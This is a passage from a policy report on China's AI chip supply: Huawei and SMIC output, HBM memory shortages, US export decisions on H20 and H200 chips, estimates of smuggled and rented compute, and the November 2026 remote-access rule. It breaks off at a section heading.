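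Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's capacity still limits the number of Ascend chips. Chan calls advanced fabrication China's main near-term bottleneck. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and concluded that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. At the yield in the example above, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about six million Ascend 950s a year, four times the number of AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Real yields may be much lower, and phones and other products need wafers too. Still, the margin is wide enough to suggest that something other than SMIC's capacity is limiting Huawei's output.

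### Memory as a separate limit

The main limit on China's production of AI chips for now is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so slow memory leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary computer memory, is China's main hope for making its own HBM. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that CXMT had started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of the output was usable. For the next generation, HBM3E, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, gives a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at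 SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E chips performed more like HBM3.

At those yields, CXMT needs 2 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each usable unit. It can afford this for a while because it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

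Huawei is rationing its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT has fast memory for generating text, and the 950PR has memory less than half as fast, which is adequate for reading a user's prompt. Epoch AI infers from the memory's speed and a photograph that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, but Tom's Hardware describes its memory as HBM. Huawei won't say who makes the memory.

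Memory should become less of a constraint on Huawei as Chinese memory production improves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, because Chinese chipmakers lack EUV. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

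### Huawei's output compared with American supply

Those ratios cover only chips with Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's total output in 2026 is much higher, because it also makes chips with foreign HBM and with the slower memory of the 950PR. Epoch AI estimated it by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 950PRs, with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
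- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs, with newly smuggled HBM

The total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100 equivalents. Almost 40% of that compute comes from the 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make them to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are speculative because it derived them from unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate, which Feith cites. It measures output in B300-equivalents, each with the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia B300, a much faster chip than the H100. IFP expects Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, and the United States to make 6.89 million. McGuire doubled public estimates of how many chips Huawei could make for a deliberately generous scenario.

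| Estimate | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | US production, 6.89 million | 1–2% |
| McGuire, 2026, median | 1 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million faster chips | under 3% |
| McGuire, 2026, generous | 2 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million faster chips | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 H100e | Nvidia, 23 million H100e | under 4% |
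| Epoch AI, 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million H100e | Nvidia, nearly 100 million H100e | about 1% |

The estimates differ partly because chips work at different speeds with different number formats. Nvidia's recent chips are especially fast with 4-bit numbers, so comparisons in that format put Huawei further behind. IFP also compared American and Chinese production in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling, and found that American production would be 21 to 49 times greater, depending on whether it used 4-bit or 8-bit speeds. Ranking chips by memory speed instead would raise Huawei's 2028 share from about 1% to about 3%.

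All of these figures are based on the chips' specifications. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be 60% as good as an H100 in practice, less than its specifications suggest. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's strongest area, but points out that distant chips in such a system share links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on the software and the workload.

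### Why China's market share can mislead

Other forecasts are far more optimistic. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

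UBS and Epoch AI could both be right, because Chinese firms can gain share in China's market without gaining share of the world's compute. Suppose Chinese firms sell 1 million AI chips a year in China and foreign firms sell 1.5 million, so the domestic share is 40%. If foreign sales fall to 110,000 and domestic sales stay the same, the domestic share rises to 90%, but China gets less than half as many new chips as before. American controls and Beijing's block on imports of Nvidia's H200 both reduce foreign sales. A count of chips also gives an Ascend 950 the same weight as a foreign chip several times as fast.

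Market share is some evidence of who will be able to sell chips in China later and of how many developers are learning to use Chinese hardware. Total compute matters more for the lag between projects.

### Training on Chinese chips

Training a large model demands more of hardware than running one, because one faulty chip or slow piece of software can delay thousands of other chips throughout the job. Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is also far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

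DeepSeek ran into these problems in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates Chinese press reports that describe a serious training failure in mid-2025 and attribute the delay of DeepSeek's next major model, V4, partly to the move from Nvidia to Ascend. Both accounts probably describe the same setback. V4 came out in April 2026, and DeepSeek placed it three to six months behind the frontier. To ChinaTalk it seemed further behind, and ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek had probably still used Nvidia chips for it.

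Evidence since then has been more favourable to Huawei. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, which ZDNet Korea (2026) describes as the first such case disclosed by a major Chinese AI company. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Ascend 910Cs had been used in the post-training of DeepSeek's V4, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

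The largest example came from Meituan, a food delivery company. It trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan didn't say who made the chips. If each had half the computing power of an H100, the cluster was about 12 times as powerful as the one DeepSeek used for V3. On two programming tests, LongCat-2.0 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lost to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It trailed GPT-5.5 and Gemini on several knowledge and mathematics tests.

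Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports two more examples of training on Chinese chips. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and released it in December 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, completed the main training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in promoting Chinese chips, but China Telecom livestreamed part of its training run for three days. The same article quotes the founder of MiniMax, who gave his company's new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

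Chinese companies can now train large models on Chinese chips, but none has yet trained one that leads the field. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be a better test of whether they can. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 and perhaps by 2027. They argue that each company has what the other lacks, because Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab, while DeepSeek has demanding models but can't buy enough compute.

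DeepSeek is also planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it equals only about 80,000 H100 equivalents. xAI had more than twice that computing power in one cluster in early 2025.

### Whether the controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency

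China's policy of building its own chip industry predates the controls. China founded SMIC in 2000, set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and wrote semiconductor self-sufficiency into its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. Critics of the controls often say that they pushed China into building the industry. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites this history to call that a myth. Feith adds that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

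That is good evidence that Beijing would have wanted its own chips anyway, but much weaker evidence that the controls made no difference. Chan, who describes the earlier plans, says they were greatly intensified by two rounds of American action, first the measures against Huawei and EUV sales under the first Trump administration and then the rules of 2022 and 2023. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise concludes that the controls accelerated a long-standing effort.

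The largest change was probably in who bought Chinese chips. Beijing had funded a chip industry for years, but Nvidia still had 90% or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, because developers had little reason to put up with worse chips and unfamiliar software. By 2025, Chinese chips had reached 41% of that market. Besides providing revenue, Huawei's customers find faults in its software and help fix them. Some of this shift might have happened without the US controls. IFP expects Beijing to keep demand for Chinese chips high through purchasing rules whatever the United States does.

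However, a stronger effort doesn't necessarily produce more chips. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received EUV machines from 2019, it would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Nobody can test this, but it fits what is known about SMIC's yields. The controls on chips gave Huawei customers, while the controls on machines and memory limited how many chips it could sell them. If Washington had restricted only the chips, it would have encouraged China to replace them with its own without doing much to hinder that.

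The controls are most likely to have caused substitution in chipmaking equipment. SMIC had little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese lithography machine while ASML would sell it a proven one. SMIC is now testing a Chinese DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that Chinese equipment makers will dramatically affect the world's technology industry by the end of the decade. But even a Chinese industry analyst whom the Global Times interviewed in November 2026 said the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck.

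### When Chinese chips could support frontier projects

The lag formula roughly converts these forecasts into dates. Suppose the leading American developer gets a tenth of Nvidia's yearly output, and a Chinese project counts as frontier if it is at most a year behind. If compute grows 2.5× and efficiency triples each year, the Chinese project needs at least 1/7.5 of the leader's compute.

One project would need about 300,000 H100e in 2026. On paper Huawei could supply that without foreign HBM, since its 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM add up to about 500,000 H100e. But Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, and those 950DTs alone come to only about 120,000. By 2028 one project would need about 1.3 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million with Chinese HBM. A project that received all of them could come close, but that would leave none for companies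 and users to run existing models. Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM, an implausible $40 billion worth, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's, but that would be enough for several projects.

The range is wider for 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases the wafers it uses for HBM 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. If Nvidia's output keeps doubling every year after 2028, each Chinese project would need about 5 million H100e, so Huawei could support two or three projects. If HBM production grows tenfold instead, which Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, Huawei could support only one.

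These estimates leave out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which would add chips but also compete with Huawei for memory. They also assume Chinese chips work as well in training as their specifications suggest. With those reservations, domestic supply could probably support one frontier project at some point between 2027 and 2030. The 2027 date depends on DeepSeek's plan for V5 working and on DeepSeek getting a large share of the chips. Several projects would have to wait until at least 2030, and probably until the early or middle 2030s. By then China may have its own EUV machines, or Huawei may have succeeded in stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, a technique it plans to introduce in its AI chips in 2030.

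## The decisions to sell H20 and H200 chips to China, and Beijing's response

Until Chinese factories can make enough good chips, Chinese developers will want American ones. Between April and December 2025, Washington changed its rules three times on which of these chips Nvidia could sell to China. Beijing then began refusing chips that Washington had approved for sale.

### A chip for running models

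Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the export limits of October 2023. Those limits covered arithmetic but not memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 very fast memory. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of the rate of the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

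The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 may therefore be better than an H100 at running models, although it counts as about a seventh of an H100e. The 1.5 million H20s therefore come to only 224,000 H100e.

The H20 is poor at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because that stage depends mostly on arithmetic. It is better at generating text, which can take most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. As these tasks take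 a larger share of compute, more of the work of building a frontier model suits the H20. A company that already had some H800s could train the basic model on those and use H20s for much of the rest.

### From the H20 ban to the Hong Kong stockpile

The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and began licensing them again in July. In August the Trump administration announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds, according to Fortune (2025). By then China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the chip, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China* reports that Nvidia told suppliers that month to stop work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200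 Export Pivot?* (2025). Its sales to China and Hong Kong in 2024 had been $17.1 billion.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25% of the revenue. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That lets in the H200 and AMD's MI325X but keeps out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. To have an application considered case by case, a seller has to certify that:

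- the total computing power of that model sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- no military or intelligence user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its remote users, and the seller has given BIS a list of those based in China and several other countries;
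- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment, though it may test a sample.

A cloud company using the chips needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that sending the chips through the United States for testing also let the government collect its 25% as a tariff. They doubt that anyone can audit compliance with these conditions well once the chips are in China.

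Beijing had already frozen purchases. In the week of the rule, officials told some companies they would approve H200s only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, according to *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (The Decoder, 2026). Later in January, Chinese officials cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000. Nvidia announced in March that it had orders and was restarting production, but by May it still had no revenue from them. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had arrived.

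The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's state planning agency approves each purchase and caps the quantity, in a system much like the American one. Most of the chips Washington had licensed had to stay outside mainland China.

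Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company said on 17 November it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but the announcement came during a scandal over its China business that led to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly losing his job.

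CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing anonymous sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were by then in storage in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue, which would cover only about 90,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 each given in *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China* (Kanchwala, 2026). Nvidia may not have counted undelivered chips as sold, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

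### Would sales keep China dependent?

The main argument for selling is that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, while sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Huang has made this argument for years and repeated it to Congress in December 2026. A company that buys Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them, and Huawei loses a customer. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some Trump officials came to a similar view, that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell could slow China's drive for independence. Sales would also earn money for Nvidia and the US Treasury.

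Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks China will never come to depend on American chips. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that China will develop its own chips "one way or another" and that American sales would give it a big boost in the meantime. The Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations also oppose the sales, as do Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The senators' statements to Huang appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

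Selling American chips to China can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips it can't sell. At present it seems to have too few chips to meet demand. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but it is consistent with the memory shortage that limits Huawei's output. While that shortage lasts, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei. Huawei has sold more than a million AI chips since the start of 2024, when the H20 was also on the market, which also suggests that imports take little business from it.

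The argument could become stronger around 2030 if Huawei has chips to spare. It is also slightly stronger for software than for revenue, because a developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's tools. But Beijing can order companies to use them anyway, and it had already pressed DeepSeek to do so.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, a year in which Washington was willing to sell. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products and depended on them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was making large sacrifices to end this dependence, and was probably more willing to make them because the stated purpose of American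 policy was to keep China dependent.

The sums were also modest. Sales of $2.4 billion were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and the Treasury's 25% share would be $600 million.

Opponents of the sales were right that China would keep replacing American chips, but the large increase in compute they feared did not happen in 2026. The chips that did reach China may still matter more than one would expect from their number, because Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and Chinese processors for running models. A delivery of 10,000 H200s contains about five times as many chips as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, and they have faster links.

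Some proposals fall between a ban and open sales. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would allow limited sales of chips that match what Chinese firms can already mass-produce. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest, so this policy would have kept the H200 off the Chinese market for now. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips matters most, and that selling a few hundred thousand H200s would be very different from selling several million.

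### How much H200 sales could have changed

The Institute for Progress estimated how much new computing power each country would gain in 2026 with and without H200 sales. The low and high cases below differ mainly in how many chips China would buy. The last column shows the result of the lag formula when R is the 8-bit ratio, compute grows 2.5× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year.

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, 8-bit | US advantage, 4-bit | Implied lag, 8-bit |
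|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21× | 49× | 18 months |
| Unlimited H200 sales, low case | 4.0× | 6.7× | 8 months |
| Unlimited H200 sales, high case | 1.3× | 2.1× | under 2 months |

The lags are only a rough guide, because the ratios compare countries rather than projects and leave out chips from earlier years. Still, a change from 21× to 4× would remove about 10 months of lag, more than most other policies in this field could add or subtract. The H200's age would not have prevented this reduction, because the institute calculated that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by buying more of the older chips, at about 50% extra cost.

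The January rule limited sales, but IFP later estimated that it could permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. That multiple depends heavily on Huawei's output, which is uncertain. A million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, which are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that a larger sale of three million chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

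### A forecast that left out the buyer's government

Erich Grunewald, who studies the supply of AI chips, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60% of that and Huawei's chips about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascend chips made illegally abroad. Converted using the chips' 8-bit computing speeds, the H200 share is roughly 430,000 H200s, close to the number Beijing had approved in January.

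If three to five companies have each received 10,000 H200s, the mainland has 30,000 to 50,000. With the rest of the forecast unchanged, H200s would then make up 9% to 15% of the total, which would fall to about 145,000 B300-equivalents, around the bottom of his range. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, the H200 share is closer to 5%.

Grunewald forecast how many chips Chinese companies would own, and 600,000 H200s would be more than he expected if those companies already own the chips in Hong Kong. But chips in storage aren't being used to train models, so the lower figure is the relevant one for the timing of AI projects.

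Most of the reasoning behind such a forecast was sound. Chinese companies wanted the chips, Washington had licensed them and Nvidia could make them. The Institute for Progress also expected Chinese companies to buy in volume, since China had no rival to the H200 and had not restricted it. But an American licence only sets the most chips that China can import, and Beijing can allow fewer, as it had with the H20 a few months earlier.

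### What stopping and starting does to the timing

A ban stops new shipments immediately, while a decision to sell can take most of a year to have any effect. Nvidia had largely wound down H200 production when Trump announced that he would allow sales to China. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that the company restarted production, paused while both governments deliberated, and restarted again in March. The first 10,000-chip deliveries came about eight months after the announcement, and Nvidia stopped shipping about three months after that. A policy that allows sales half the time may therefore supply chips for much less than half the time.

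The US government licensed some buyers for up to 100,000 H200s, but they received about 10,000. For a company with no other chips, getting a tenth of the licensed number would add nearly 14 months to its lag. The big Chinese companies also have older chips, Huawei chips and chips rented abroad, so the real delay is surely shorter.

The interruptions may also bring Chinese projects closer together. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are close to a real example of companies waiting for the same hardware, because Beijing could release them all at once. If it did so now and six companies received 100,000 each, these chips alone would put all six level with one another, about 19 months behind a leading American developer with 2.3 million H100e (a tenth of Nvidia's output for 2026). If Beijing gave the chips to two companies instead, both would be about 12 months behind, just close enough to count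 as near-simultaneous with the leader. Each year the chips stay in storage would add about five and a half months to those lags if the leader's compute keeps growing 2.5× a year.

Chinese companies have started to plan around the interruptions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. A Chinese industry analyst told Global Times that companies intending to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. If companies rewrite their software for Huawei's hardware, some of that work will remain useful even if H200 sales resume. A series of short bans could therefore encourage companies to switch to domestic chips almost as much as a permanent ban would, while letting more American chips into China.

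## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the remote-access rule of November 2026

By November 2026, very few of the H200s that the US government had licensed were running in mainland China. Chinese developers got much more American computing power from restricted chips smuggled into the country and from chips rented in data centres abroad. Renting appeared to be lawful until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect.

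### How much compute China has

There is no reliable public count of the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated the number by adding up the chips obtained by each route.

| Route | Central estimate, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
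| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable. It starts from data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies use, adds allowances for sites elsewhere, and multiplies the result to cover unreported rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity Chinese firms use, and none would say.

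A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared figures only after they had finished, which makes the match more convincing, but the second warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Based on the April figures, smuggling and renting supplied about 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than half of the total. Without them, R (the leader's compute divided by the follower's) would have been about twice as high for a typical Chinese project. If compute grows 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, doubling R adds a little over four months to the lag, so the gaps in the controls seem to have shortened Chinese developers' lag by roughly that much.

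### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each end.

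To estimate smuggling from the export end, Epoch AI collected court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then added an allowance for undetected smuggling, which brought the estimate to 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million).

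For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for buyers who don't use these sellers. This method gave an estimate of 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI then combined the two results, giving more weight to the export end.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range is 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 H100e of smuggling, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. The other method multiplies two very uncertain numbers. Its lowest assumptions for 2024 give fewer than 8,000 chips and its highest give 1.8 million.

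The two methods are also not fully independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in mid-2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. The rough agreement between the results is therefore only modest support for either.

Epoch AI's median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Roughly half of the difference comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count (466,000 against 378,000), and the rest from its assumption that more of the chips were newer and faster.

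A smuggled chip probably contributes less to a frontier project than a rented one. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on a single cluster of 2,048. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a large smuggled cluster if its chips failed. But the biggest alleged smuggling schemes involved tens of thousands of chips, so some buyers may have built large clusters.

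### Rented chips

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that renting supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling about 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share in November at about a fifth. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it came from a different model, so the lower figure is not evidence that renting declined. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October.

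Analysts agree less about the amounts than about the shares. ChinaTalk puts rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a Chinese total of about 6 million. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, reports that the Institute for Progress forecasts a total of only 1.7 million for the end of 2026, of which about 400,000 would be rented. The rented figure looks too low, because the Johor and Batam sites added more than that in ten months. The disagreement matters less for the lag, because the formula depends on what share of its compute a project loses.

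Rented chips are especially useful for frontier work because they are newer than most chips in China and are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk's figure for the rented share rises from a fifth to a third if only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are counted. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

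Long-distance delays now seem unlikely to keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk wrote in April that they probably would. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another, so the distance between the data centre and Beijing matters very little.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it (BIS, 2026). The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

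The rule covers data centres outside the United States that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, usually rounded to 750. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had about 32 million TPP, so the threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs.

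Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips or servers to such a data centre needs a licence. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the data centre's owner or operator also needs one if the centre starts renting to these companies after the chips arrive. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the seller knew that it rents to these companies. BIS decides each application individually. It exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems.

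A separate licence requirement applies to all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except those between approved companies.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

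### Whether BIS can regulate a service

US export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. Renting out a chip moves none of these, so BIS used to treat rentals as outside its rules. BIS now argues that switching a data centre from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a transfer of the chips.

WilmerHale doubt that the law clearly allows this, partly because BIS had supported a bill to give itself the power. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, expects Congress to pass stricter chip laws, including this bill.

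BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. A rule from that month restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this as covering chips in another country if a Chinese company is their main remote user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

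The legal doubt may matter less than it seems. BIS can clearly refuse future chip exports to a data centre, and a company that rents out Nvidia chips will usually want to buy the next generation. Most operators would probably give up their Chinese customers rather than risk being cut off while a court decided the question. The threat would matter less to an operator with no plans to buy more chips.

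### The first weeks

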